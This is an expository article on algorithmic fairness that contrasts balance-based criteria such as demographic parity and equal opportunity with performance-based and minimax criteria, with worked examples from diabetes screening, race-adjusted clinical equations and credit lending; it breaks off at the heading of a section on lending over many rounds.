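# Performance-based and balance-based fairness in predictive decisions

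## Two meanings of fair prediction

Banks, hospitals, schools and courts act on predictions about individual people. For example, a clinic tests patients it considers likely to have undiagnosed diabetes, and a lender approves applicants it expects to repay. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether such predictions serve different groups justly. The groups may be races, sexes, age bands or any other division of a population. Most researchers in the field are computer scientists and statisticians, and they have proposed many formal tests of fairness. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists twenty of them in a table.

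Most well-known fairness tests are balance-based, meaning they require some statistic, such as the approval rate or the error rate, to be equal across groups. A smaller family is performance-based. These tests compare the errors a group suffers with those it would have suffered under the best predictor available for that group, whatever happens to other groups. *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (Blum and Lykouris, 2019) distinguishes being treated equally from being treated well, which is what groups care about in many settings. The two requirements can conflict, because a decision-maker can sometimes reach equality only by predicting one group worse than necessary.

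### The setting

A person has features x, such as age, income or the result of a blood test. A predictor f turns these features into a decision f(x), which is 1 for a positive decision (lend, admit, screen) and 0 for a negative one. The true outcome y is also 1 or 0, depending on, for example, whether the person would have repaid the loan or had the disease. Often a model first computes a risk r(x) between 0 and 1, and the decision-maker says yes if the risk is above some threshold. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) counts even a simple rule, such as starting mammography at 40, as a healthcare algorithm, since a fixed age can serve one group of patients worse than another.

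Groups may overlap. For example, a seventy-year-old woman belongs to both the group of women and the group of people over sixty-five. The base rate of a group is the share of its members for whom y = 1. A predictor's false positive rate in a group is the share of members with y = 0 whom it marks as 1, and its false negative rate is the share of members with y = 1 whom it marks as 0.

### Definitions that compare groups

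Write A and B for two groups. *Demographic parity* requires equal rates of positive decisions:

Pr[f(x) = 1 | A] = Pr[f(x) = 1 | B]

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by approving qualified applicants in group A and unqualified ones in group B, as long as the lender approves the same percentage of each group. Second, it rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. If 60% of A and 40% of B would repay, lending to exactly those people violates demographic parity.

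Their replacements bring in the true outcome. *Equal opportunity* concerns only the people with y = 1, such as those who would repay, and requires that the same share of them get a positive decision in each group. That is the same thing as equal false negative rates:

Pr[f(x) = 1 | y = 1, A] = Pr[f(x) = 1 | y = 1, B]

*Equalized odds* adds the matching condition for people with y = 0, so that false positive rates agree as well:

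Pr[f(x) = 1 | y = k, A] = Pr[f(x) = 1 | y = k, B], for k = 0 and k = 1

A perfect predictor passes both, since its error rates are zero everywhere. A cruder relative, *equality of accuracy*, which *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) sets beside equalized odds, lumps the two kinds of error together:

Pr[f(x) ≠ y | A] = Pr[f(x) ≠ y | B]

Exact equality is rarely realistic, and Bian and You write several of these conditions as a gap that must stay below a small tolerance.

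*Calibration* concerns risks instead of decisions. A model is calibrated for a group g if, among the members to whom it assigns a risk of p, a share p turn out to have the outcome:

Pr[y = 1 | r(x) = p, g] = p, for every p

Calibration is a performance requirement, although it can look like a balance requirement because people often state it for two groups side by side. The check for each group uses only that group's outcomes, so it never requires making predictions worse for one group because they are poor for the other. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, since a model that assigns every member of a group the group's base rate is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between members.

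These definitions also conflict with one another. In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) work through a case with 100 people in each group, a base rate of 20% in one group and 30% in the other, and a test that is right for 80% of the people with the outcome and 80% of those without it. The error rates are equal, but a positive result means a 50% risk in the group with the lower base rate and about a 63% risk in the other. For each result to mean the same thing in both groups, the test would need a false positive rate of about 39% in the group with the higher base rate, nearly double the original 20%. The conflict disappears only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, so choosing one of these equalities usually means giving up another.

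### Comparing each group with its own best result

Performance-based fairness starts from a *benchmark class* H, a set of predictors that somebody could have used instead. Let err_g(f) be the share of group g that f gets wrong. The requirement is that, for every group g,

err_g(f) ≤ [min over h in H of err_g(h)] + ε

where ε is a small allowance. In words: H contains no predictor that serves any group noticeably better than f does. The minimum is separate for each group, so the predictor that sets the standard for A may be useless for B. Blum and Lykouris put it as a complaint that a group could bring. A rule f is unfair to g if some other rule in the family performs significantly better on g, and that other rule is the witness.

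Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, study the same requirement for large collections of groups. They acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the choice of H and of the groups. A decision-maker who wants to discriminate can satisfy the requirement by filling H with predictors that are all bad for the targeted group, or by deleting the features that identify it. Rothblum and Yona conclude that the choice of H and the choice of groups both need scrutiny.

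### A population of 900 and 100

Suppose group A has 900 members and group B has 100. The best predictor in H for A gets 5% of its members wrong, the best for B gets 15% wrong, and no predictor outside H does better. Perhaps the outcome is noisier in B, or the available features carry less information about its members. Let the balance requirement be equal accuracy, with ε set to zero, and compare three predictors by their errors on A and B.

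| Error on A, error on B | People wrong in A | People wrong in B | Balance | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 15% | 45 | 15 | fails | passes |
| 15%, 15% | 135 | 15 | passes | fails |
| 5%, 25% | 45 | 25 | fails | fails |

A regulator who requires equal error rates will reject the (5%, 15%) predictor, and the predictor's owner can comply by moving to (15%, 15%). This adds 90 errors in A and removes none in B. The (15%, 15%) predictor is Pareto dominated, meaning that another predictor does at least as well for every group and better for at least one. Achieving equality by making the better-served group worse off without helping anyone else is called *levelling down*. Philosophers disagree about whether it can ever be worth doing.

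The (5%, 25%) predictor has a different fault, because it makes errors on ten members of B that an available predictor would have avoided. It fails both tests, but the gap between the groups is not enough to identify this fault, since the (5%, 15%) predictor also has a gap, and nobody can narrow that one by helping B. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor has to know the lowest attainable error for each group.

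No single predictor can pass both tests here. Equality would require A and B to have the same error, which must be at least 15% because that is the best attainable for B, but the performance-based requirement allows at most 5% for A. In general, the two requirements can hold together only when the groups' best attainable errors are equal (or, with an allowance, differ by no more than ε). Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, call this a very special case, and there is no obvious reason to expect it in real populations. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) describes a similar conflict in trained models, where fairness penalties often produce models on which one group could do better without the others doing worse. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) accordingly evaluates methods on how much they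 reduce performance as well as on the gap that remains between groups.

There is still an argument for the (15%, 15%) predictor, based on incentives. Hardt and colleagues argue for equalized odds partly because it shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who can respond by gathering better data. Similarly, a bank that must give up 90 correct decisions in A because it predicts B badly has more reason to improve its predictions for B than a bank that is free to stay at (5%, 15%). The strength of this incentive depends on who is harmed by the 90 errors. Banks bear much of the cost of bad loans, but when a hospital misdiagnoses 90 more patients, most of the harm falls on the patients.

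### Protecting only the worst-predicted group

*Minimax fairness* is a near relation of the performance-based requirement. It selects the predictor whose largest group error is as small as possible:

choose f to minimise [max over g of err_g(f)]

*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) proposed minimax fairness for classification, and *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) supplied algorithms with proofs that they converge. Both teams prefer minimax fairness to equal errors because no group does worse under it. Suppose a predictor gives every group the same error e. The smallest achievable worst-group error, m, is then at most e, and no group's error exceeds m under a minimax predictor.

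However, the minimax criterion protects only the group with the highest error. With the groups of 900 and 100, predictors at (5%, 15%), (10%, 15%) and (15%, 15%) all have a worst error of 15%, so the criterion ranks them equally. Martinez and colleagues break such ties by admitting only predictors that no other predictor dominates, which leaves (5%, 15%). Diana and colleagues at first chose the tied predictor with the fewest errors overall. With three or more groups, that choice can still serve a small group badly, so they next developed a lexicographic version, which minimises the highest group error, then the second-highest, then the third-highest, and so on.

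Minimax fairness has a more serious problem than ties. Suppose instead that the lender has only two predictors to choose from. The first has error rates of 5% on group A and 20% on group B, and the second has 14% on A and 15% on B. Minimax fairness selects the second because its worst group error rate is 15%, compared with 20% for the first. This choice misclassifies 5 fewer people in B but 81 more in A. Neither predictor passes the performance-based test, since each has a higher error rate than the other on one group. To pass, a predictor would need error rates of 5% on A and 15% on B.

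### One model per group

The lender can achieve that by using each predictor on the group it suits. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) develop this approach in general in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*. The decision-maker trains a separate model on each group's data, then looks up each person's group and applies that group's model. If each model is the best in H for its group, the combination meets the performance-based requirement with ε = 0, even though it may lie outside H.

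In an example from Dwork and colleagues, one feature predicts the outcome perfectly, but in opposite directions for two groups. A positive value means y = 1 in the majority group, while a negative value means y = 1 in the minority group. The most accurate linear rule that ignores group membership is right for everyone in the majority and wrong for everyone in the minority. Adding membership as an input doesn't solve the problem, because a linear rule still gives the feature the same weight for everybody, and no such rule does better than chance on both groups. Two linear rules with opposite signs, one for each group, make no errors. Dwork and colleagues also prove that, for linear rules and for decision trees of limited size, there are populations in which the best single rule has an error rate at least 25 percentage points higher than that of the best pair.

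Martinez and colleagues show that a single model, if flexible enough and trained on unlimited data, reaches the minimum error for every group when the features predict the outcome in the same way in every group. It comes close when the features nearly reveal each person's group.

One precondition for using a separate model for each group is that the groups don't overlap. If a clinic has a model for women and a model for people over sixty-five, and the models disagree about a woman of seventy, the method gives no way to choose between them. The clinic could treat every combination of attributes as its own group, but ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, warn that a model trained on the few members of such an intersection easily overfits, meaning it learns chance patterns in its sample. For decisions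 that arrive one at a time, Blum and Lykouris found an algorithm that handles overlapping groups without this splitting.

The decision-maker must also know each person's group when making the decision. In credit and insurance, as Diana and colleagues note, the law may forbid using it as an input. Elsewhere the information is missing, for instance because hospitals have removed it from shared records to comply with privacy rules. Cai and colleagues address this by learning the groups during training. One model sorts people by their features, and each resulting group gets its own predictor. They require that this predictor do at least as well on its group as the model trained on everyone, and at least as well as any other group's predictor. This is the performance-based requirement with a very small benchmark class. Because the groups come from the sorting model, the guarantee does not directly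 cover women, Black patients, or any other group a regulator might have in mind.

### The correct decision or a particular one

The suitable kind of requirement depends a good deal on what the person affected by the decision wants. Blum and Lykouris concentrate on cases where people want the decision to be correct. A student benefits from an honors class only if ready for the work, and otherwise risks a damaged academic record. A microloan can hurt a borrower who fails to repay it, and a drug may harm patients it does not suit. In these cases a false positive does not help the person who receives it, so neither group has reason to want 90 extra errors in A. Blum and Lykouris contrast these cases with recidivism prediction, where the defendant wants a low score whether or not it is accurate, while the court wants an accurate one. They accept that balance requirements are useful there for exposing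 inequities.

Paulus and Kent, writing about medicine, draw much the same distinction. They call a decision polar if one answer is better for the person regardless of the facts. For example, a patient wants to receive a scarce donor organ, and a parent wants to avoid an investigation for child abuse. Whether to take a statin is a non-polar decision, because patient and doctor both want the risk estimate to be right. Paulus and Kent think that disputes about fairness belong to polar decisions, and that for non-polar ones it is enough for the model to be unbiased in each group. They cite a set of equations in actual use that has separate models for white and African-American patients, introduced after the Framingham heart-risk score performed poorly for ethnic minorities.

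The error rate err_g counts a missed infection and a needless test as one error each, so wanting a correct decision still differs slightly from wanting the fewest errors. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, examined a calculator that estimates the risk of urinary infection in feverish young children to help doctors decide whether to insert a catheter. A revised version dropped race as an input and came closer to equal opportunity between Black children and others. The researchers then valued the outcomes for the children, accounting for the downsides of each route through diagnosis and treatment. The average value changed only from 0.9504 to 0.9499, and the difference between the groups shrank by a statistically insignificant amount. Equal opportunity is a balance statistic, but a benchmark that only counts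 errors could mislead in the same way.

A prediction's polarity also depends on how it is used. Doctors use the same estimate of kidney function to set drug doses, where the patient wants it to be accurate, and to prioritise patients for transplants, where a patient may benefit if it understates their kidney function.

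## Diabetes screening: equal rates against a common risk threshold

About one American in ten has type 2 diabetes, which can damage the heart, kidneys and eyes. People diagnosed early can take medication and change their diet. But a screening test costs money and sometimes means losing a day's pay, so doctors recommend it only to people with at least a moderate risk. Patients and doctors both want the risk estimate to be accurate, and patients don't compete for the test, since the United States could regularly screen every adult if that made medical sense. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used this case in *Designing equitable algorithms* to work out how balance requirements affect patients.

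The researchers used data on about 18,000 nonpregnant patients aged 18 to 70 from the 2011–2018 rounds of a US health survey that combines interviews with laboratory tests. They estimated each patient's risk of diabetes from age, body mass index (BMI), and race or ethnicity. They then used the survey's blood tests to check the estimates against actual disease, including undiagnosed cases.

### Where the threshold comes from

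Suppose a test costs c, counting money, time and discomfort, and detecting a case of diabetes brings a benefit b. For a patient with risk r, the expected gain from screening is

r × b − c

which is positive when r is greater than c/b. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, working with the same survey, set the cost of a test at 1 and the benefit of a detected case at 70. That puts the threshold at 1/70, or about 1.4%, close to the 1.5% that earlier medical research recommends and that both teams use.

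With these values, screening 100 people costs 100. If each person has a 2% risk, screening finds two cases, worth 140. If each has a 1% risk, it finds one case, worth 70. A person exactly at the threshold neither gains nor loses from screening on average. If costs and benefits are the same for everyone, a common threshold is the best policy for each patient given the available information, and therefore for each group.

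### What equal rates do to patients

Under the common threshold, doctors would recommend screening for 76% of White patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients. These unequal rates violate demographic parity. The threshold also violates equal opportunity, because it misses 1.7% of White patients with diabetes but less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues then worked out which thresholds would satisfy each criterion.

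| Policy | White threshold | Asian threshold | Result (White, Asian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold | 1.5% | 1.5% | Screening rates of 76% and 93%; false negative rates of 1.7% and under 0.1% |
| Equal screening rates | about 1% | about 2.5% | Screening rates of 85% and 85% |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.9% | 2.5% | False negative rates of 0.7% and 0.7% |

The common threshold selects about 85% of all patients, so the researchers equalized screening rates by taking the riskiest 85% of each group. This adds roughly 9% of White patients, whose risks lie between about 1% and 1.5%, and for whom the test's drawbacks outweigh its benefits on average. It also removes roughly 8% of Asian patients, whose risks lie between 1.5% and about 2.5%, along with about 5% of Hispanic patients and 3% of Black patients. The patients removed could have expected to benefit from the test.

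The equal-rates policy gives no patient a better decision than the common threshold does. White patients with a risk above 1.5% are screened under both policies, and Asian patients below 1.5% are screened under neither. The common threshold therefore Pareto dominates the equal-rates policy. Levelling down leaves the worse-served group as it was, but the equal-rates policy makes all four groups worse off.

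Equalizing false negative rates means that fewer White patients with diabetes go undetected, which benefits those patients. But doctors can find them only by testing all White patients with a risk between 0.9% and 1.5%, and for that band as a whole the burden of testing outweighs the benefit of detecting cases. Anyone who thinks 1.7% is too many missed cases has a reason to value detection more highly and lower the threshold for everybody. A threshold of 0.9% would make sense if detecting a case were worth about 111 tests, but then it would make sense for Asian patients too. The equal-rates policy instead raises the Asian threshold to 2.5%, so more Asian patients with diabetes go undetected.

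### Infra-marginality

The common threshold applies the same standard to everyone but produces very different screening rates across groups. To see how, suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, every patient has either a 1% or a 4% risk, and doctors screen everyone above 1.5%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 1% risk | 300 | 100 |
| People at 4% risk | 700 | 900 |
| Screening rate | 70% | 90% |
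| False negative rate | 9.7% | 2.7% |
| False positive rate | 69% | 90% |

The policy gives any two people with the same risk the same decision, whichever group they belong to. The error rates differ only because risk is distributed differently in the two groups. An auditor comparing false negative rates would still conclude that the policy neglects group A, and one comparing false positive rates would conclude that it burdens group B with needless tests.

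Economists and statisticians call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. The margin is the point at which the decision changes from no to yes, and comparing two groups' margins shows whether they face the same standard. Screening rates and error rates also count people far from the margin, so they depend heavily on how risk is distributed within each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a group's average true risk equals its base rate, whatever features go into the estimate, so groups with different base rates must have different risk distributions.

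In the 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove that, for almost every set of group risk distributions, no policy that makes the best decision for each patient satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates. "Almost every" is a technical term here. Some distributions do give equal rates, but a tiny change to one group's distribution is enough to break the equality. The theorem concerns exact equality, so a regulator who allowed some tolerance could accept a common threshold when the groups were similar. But in the diabetes data, the screening rates of White and Asian patients are 17 percentage points apart. The same researchers found a similar gap in a slightly smaller sample from the survey, with screening rates of 69% and 81% and false positive rates of 67% and 79%.

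Infra-marginality also weakens the argument by Hardt and colleagues that requiring equal error rates gives decision-makers a reason to collect better data. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that false positive rates generally differ when base rates differ, even if the information about both groups is excellent. A clinic could collect much more data on its Asian patients and still have unequal error rates, unless its predictions became perfect.

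Comparing error rates is more informative when a task should be equally hard for every group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite research in which leading speech recognition systems made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers. Different base rates of diabetes can explain unequal error rates in screening, but transcription has no comparable difference between groups. The likely cause was a shortage of recordings of Black speakers in the training data.

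### Leaving race out of the model

The risk estimates compared with the common threshold use race and ethnicity as inputs, which another popular fairness rule forbids. That rule is neither balance-based nor performance-based, because it restricts a prediction's inputs and sets no standard for its results. The law may impose such a rule in lending, but in medicine the main dispute is whether doctors should want it.

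A model that uses only age and BMI underestimates diabetes risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimates it for White patients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give two examples. The model estimates a risk of about 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5, which is too low for screening, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that estimate have diabetes. It estimates a risk of 1.9% for a 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5, which is high enough for screening, though only 1.3% of such patients have diabetes.

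Across the whole sample, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would get one they would be better off without. Combined with the screening rates under the common threshold, these figures imply that doctors would screen roughly 79% of Asian patients and 85% of White patients, so the group at higher risk would be screened less often. According to the 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a nominal threshold of 1.5% on race-blind estimates works like a threshold of about 1% for White patients and 3% for Asian patients.

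The race-blind model fails a performance-based test for both Asian and White patients if the benchmark class contains the model that uses race. It may pass if every model in the class leaves race out, which is the weakness Rothblum and Yona identified.

Other information does not easily replace race here. Coots and colleagues tried a race-blind model with about ten more inputs, including waist circumference, family history of diabetes, income and health insurance, but its estimates were still wrong in the same directions.

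Including race doesn't guarantee accurate estimates either, because the data may record the outcome badly. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a second model, with race as an input, to predict whether a doctor had ever diagnosed the patient with diabetes. Measured against the fuller record that included blood tests, this model underestimated risk in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, perhaps partly because they have less access to doctors. Checking calibration against doctors' diagnoses alone would not have revealed the problem.

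### The case against race in medical prediction

*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) lists four arguments that critics of race-based prediction have made:

- Race is a social category, not a biological one.
- Nobody has established a causal link between race and the illness.
- Using race may perpetuate or worsen health inequities.
- Many people find it offensive.

The usual reply to the first two is that a predictor needs only a statistical association with the outcome. Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, compares race with family history of breast cancer. Doctors use family history because it helps them predict the disease, though it might be irrelevant if they knew everything about a patient's DNA and environment. Race may likewise stand in for living conditions, medical care or exposure to racism that nobody has measured directly.

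This reply is sound for patients who resemble those in the data, but an association can fail for other patients. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2025) discusses a heart-failure score that helps hospitals decide whom to admit to intensive care. The score assigns lower risk to Black patients because fewer of them died in hospital in the training data. One possible explanation is that Black people had less access to cardiologists, so those who did reach specialist care were unusually healthy. If so, the score could underestimate the danger to Black patients in a hospital that treats many people with poor access to care. Knowing why race predicts an outcome therefore helps a doctor judge where the prediction will hold.

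In the other two arguments, critics fear that a race adjustment in everyday medical software teaches doctors and patients to see racial groups as biologically different, and that it stigmatizes people who already distrust the health system. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that such harms could outweigh the benefits of more accurate screening. They add that some people oppose using race on principle, because they think it wrong to decide anything about a person based on group membership. Figures on health outcomes can't settle that objection, but they do show the harm to health from acting on it.

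### Kidney function

The best-known medical formula from which race has been removed is the one for kidney function. Doctors can't easily measure how fast the kidneys filter blood, so they estimate it from the level of creatinine, a waste product, along with age, sex and other features. The older equations gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same readings. Critics objected that this made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were and lowered these patients' priority for specialist care and transplants.

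Many hospitals responded by applying the equation for non-Black patients to everyone. Coots, Linn and colleagues argue that this made the estimates for Black patients worse. The original adjustment was meant to make the equation accurate for both groups, and without it Black patients typically appeared sicker than they were, which could lead to wrong diagnoses and unnecessary treatment. Researchers later found a better solution by replacing race with a second blood marker, cystatin C, which gave approximately calibrated estimates.

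The American Heart Association's newer heart-risk equations, PREVENT, also omit race. They include a measure of deprivation in the patient's zip code, and their developers report good calibration for Black patients. So whether leaving race out makes a model less accurate depends on whether researchers can find and measure the factors that race was standing in for. The extra inputs in the diabetes model did not capture those factors.

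Donor kidneys are scarce, and a policymaker may reasonably want Black patients to receive a larger share of them. Coots, Linn and colleagues would rather policymakers make that choice openly in the rules for allocating kidneys than through an inaccurate estimate of kidney function, which also affects diagnoses and drug treatment.

### How much patients gain when race is included

The race-blind diabetes model makes large errors, but Coots and colleagues found that correcting them brings surprisingly little benefit. Most people get the same recommendation with or without race in the model: 84% of Asian patients, 93% of White patients, 96% of Hispanic patients and 97% of Black patients. Most of those whose recommendation changes have a risk close to the threshold, where the benefits and drawbacks of screening nearly balance.

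If a test costs $100, the Asian patient described earlier, whose true risk is near 2%, loses an expected $40 by not being tested (70 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.4 of the cost of a test). The White patient, whose risk is 1.3%, loses about $9 by being tested. Including race in the risk prediction is worth an average of a little under $8 per Asian patient, $1.60 per White patient, about five cents per Hispanic patient and about four cents per Black patient. These figures assume that detecting diabetes is equally valuable in every group and at every age. If the benefit varies between groups, the gain from including race is probably larger.

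In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis for three other diseases. They report benefit in units, where one unit is the value of giving the intervention to one person who has the disease or would develop it, before subtracting the cost of the intervention.

| Disease and intervention | Same recommendation with or without race | Benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Gain from adding race, per 10,000 people |
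|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease, statins | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer, preventive drugs | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer, CT scan | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

No racial or ethnic group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people for any of the diseases. The gain for breast cancer is the smallest in absolute terms but is more than 4% of the benefit from the race-blind model. The researchers assumed that the existing models that include race were accurate, and they produced the race-blind estimates by averaging over racial groups. A race-blind model built from scratch with other inputs to compensate for omitting race might lose less.

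The case for leaving race out is stronger than the miscalibration alone would suggest, because Coots, Linn and colleagues estimate that including race raises the total benefit of diabetes screening by only 0.2%. If leaving race out increased trust enough to bring in 0.2% more patients, and those patients were typical, the gain would roughly offset the loss. Nobody seems to know whether it would increase trust that much. Manski knew of no research on how many Americans object to the use of race in risk assessment, and thought it a serious mistake to let the objection halt work on better predictions. Even if the total benefit stayed the same, the average loss per person would be largest for Asian patients.

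The same reasoning suggests that equal screening rates would do limited harm per person, since they move the thresholds about as far as leaving race out does. But it is harder to see who would benefit. A diabetes test is valuable for its medical benefit to the patient, so a White patient at 1% risk is no better off because White and Asian patients are screened at the same rate. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues conclude that equal error rates are difficult to justify here by their consequences.

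These small numbers all depend on doctors being able to offer the test to everyone who would benefit. If the budget covered only the riskiest half of Americans, the diabetes threshold would rise to about 6%, and Coots and colleagues estimate that racial minorities would gain about ten times as much from including race. In the later study, they supposed that only the riskiest quarter of patients, those with a cardiovascular risk above 12%, could have statins. Including race then gave Black patients about 80 units of benefit per 10,000 people beyond the 533 they got without it. Statins are worth taking from a risk of 7.5%, so a patient wrongly ranked below the 12% cutoff can miss a substantial expected benefit.

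## Loans: when approval helps and when it harms

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups, A and B. It makes money only on people whose chance of repayment is above its break-even point, and 600 applicants in A and 300 in B are above it. If the bank approves exactly those people, its approval rates are 60% and 30%, which violates demographic parity. To comply while still making 900 loans, it could approve the 450 applicants most likely to repay in each group, a rate of 45%. It would then refuse 150 applicants in A who are above the break-even point and approve 150 in B who are below it.

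In diabetes screening, a change like this hurt patients on both sides because the threshold was based on the patient's own harms and benefits. The bank's break-even point is based on its own profits and losses, and the borrower's may be lower. Whether the 150 extra borrowers in B gain from their loans depends on which side of their own break-even point they fall.

### Two break-even points

Let ρ be an applicant's chance of repaying. If a repaid loan earns the bank u₊ and a default costs it u₋, the bank expects a profit when

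ρ > u₋ / (u₊ + u₋)

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, treat the borrower in the same way. Repaying raises the borrower's credit score by c₊ points and defaulting lowers it by c₋ points, so the expected change from getting a loan is

Δ = ρc₊ − (1 − ρ)c₋

In their simulation, a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default removes 150, so a borrower breaks even on average with about a 67% chance of repaying (150/225). If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even at 80%. An applicant with a 75% chance of repaying would therefore gain about 19 points on average from a loan that the bank expects to lose money on. An applicant with a 60% chance would lose 15 points on average.

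Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's break-even point is always higher than the borrower's, because a default costs the bank the sum it lent while a repayment earns it only the interest. On that assumption, a bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. The assumption would fail for a lender that profits from people who are likely to default, for instance through high fees.

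### The outcome curve

A group's average score change adds up the effects on everyone who gets a loan:

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x), summed over all scores x

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people whom the bank approves, and Δ(x) is the expected change for a borrower with that score. Refused applicants count as zero. The *outcome curve* plots Δμ against the group's approval rate, with the bank approving the lowest-risk applicants first. The curve rises while the next borrower's score is above the point where borrowers break even, and then it falls.

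To illustrate the curve with numbers, suppose that of the 1,000 applicants in B, 300 have a 90% chance of repaying, 100 have a 75% chance, 200 have a 60% chance and 400 have a 40% chance.

| Approval rate in B | Average score change in B | Position on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +15.8 | The bank's most profitable rate |
| 40% | +17.6 | The peak |
| 45% | +16.9 | Relative improvement |
| 60% | +14.6 | Relative harm |
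| 80% | +2.6 | Relative harm |
| 100% | −9.4 | Active harm |

*Relative improvement* means the group does better than it would under a bank that only maximises profit. *Relative harm* means it does worse than that, even if its average score rises. *Active harm* means its average score falls. With these figures, relative harm starts at an approval rate of 52.5% and active harm at about 84%.

Approving 45% of each group therefore helps B. Of the 150 extra borrowers, 100 gain about 19 points each and 50 lose 15 points each, for a net gain of 1,125 points. But if the 150 people refused in A each had a 90% chance of repaying, together they lose an expected 7,875 points.

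### How the bank chooses the common rate

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates, but the bank can choose the rate. Suppose a repaid loan earns one unit of profit, a default costs four, and all 600 good risks in A have a 90% chance of repaying. Each loan to one of them earns half a unit on average, while each loan to someone in B with a 60% chance of repaying loses one unit on average. If A has more than twice as many members as B, raising the common rate from 40% to 60% earns the bank more in A than it loses in B. The bank will choose 60%, which puts B in the region of relative harm.

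Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population, a bank under demographic parity will approve that group's members at nearly the rate the bank would choose for the majority, because over-lending to a small group costs the bank little. This can cause the group relative or even active harm.

Equal opportunity, which requires the bank to approve the same share of each group's would-be repayers, can lead to over-lending in the same way, but it can also lead to under-lending. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each. In B, 300 have a 95% chance of repaying and 700 have a 5% chance, while in A, 600 have a 90% chance and 400 have a 70% chance. A bank with a break-even point of 80% approves the 300 and the 600. It approves 89% of the would-be repayers in B but only 66% of those in A, since many of the 400 people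 it refuses in A would have repaid. The cheapest way to equalize these shares is to refuse about 78 of the 300 applicants it would have approved in B. This lowers B's approval rate, which was already the lower of the two, and helps nobody in A. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases to high inequality within the disadvantaged group.

Neither rule is better for the disadvantaged group in every population. Equal opportunity tends to be safer when the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but one is shifted lower, because it then requires less additional lending.

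### The credit-score simulation

Liu and colleagues tested the model on about 300,000 credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. They compared Black borrowers with white non-Hispanic borrowers and set the groups' population shares at 18% and 82%. Borrowers counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The researchers then calculated the thresholds a profit-maximising bank would choose under no fairness rule, under demographic parity, and under equal opportunity.

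| Bank's loss on a default, relative to its profit on a repaid loan | Bank's break-even point | Demographic parity, effect on Black borrowers | Equal opportunity, effect on Black borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 80% | Average score falls (active harm) | No active harm |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | No active harm | No active harm |

In the 4-to-1 case, equal opportunity changed Black borrowers' average score by about as much as unconstrained profit maximisation did. Demographic parity caused active harm because it required the same approval rate for both groups, and the bank kept that rate close to the one that suited its much larger group of white customers. A bank that loses ten times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan lends less to both groups, so even the shared rate stayed below the point of active harm. Whether a fairness rule causes harm can therefore depend on how readily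 the bank lends.

The simulation is better evidence that harm is possible than that it is common. The score distributions and repayment rates are real, but the researchers assumed the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150. They also assumed that a refusal does an applicant no harm. In their model, the harm of wrongly refusing people appears only as a growing gap between groups whose members can build credit and groups whose members can't.

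If a bank underestimates the scores of the disadvantaged group, it lends that group too little under every policy, and a rule that raises approvals is more likely to help. The case for demographic parity is therefore stronger where there is good reason to think the scores are biased against a group.

Liu and colleagues also propose an alternative to both rules. The bank would choose the approval rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most without giving up more than a fixed amount of profit. In the earlier example, it would approve 40% of B and give up 25 units of profit, where one unit is the gain from a repaid loan. Like performance-based fairness, this rule sets a target for B that depends only on what is attainable for B. But it measures the effect on borrowers instead of the number of errors, and it works only if the bank can predict that effect reasonably well.

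### Lending over many rounds

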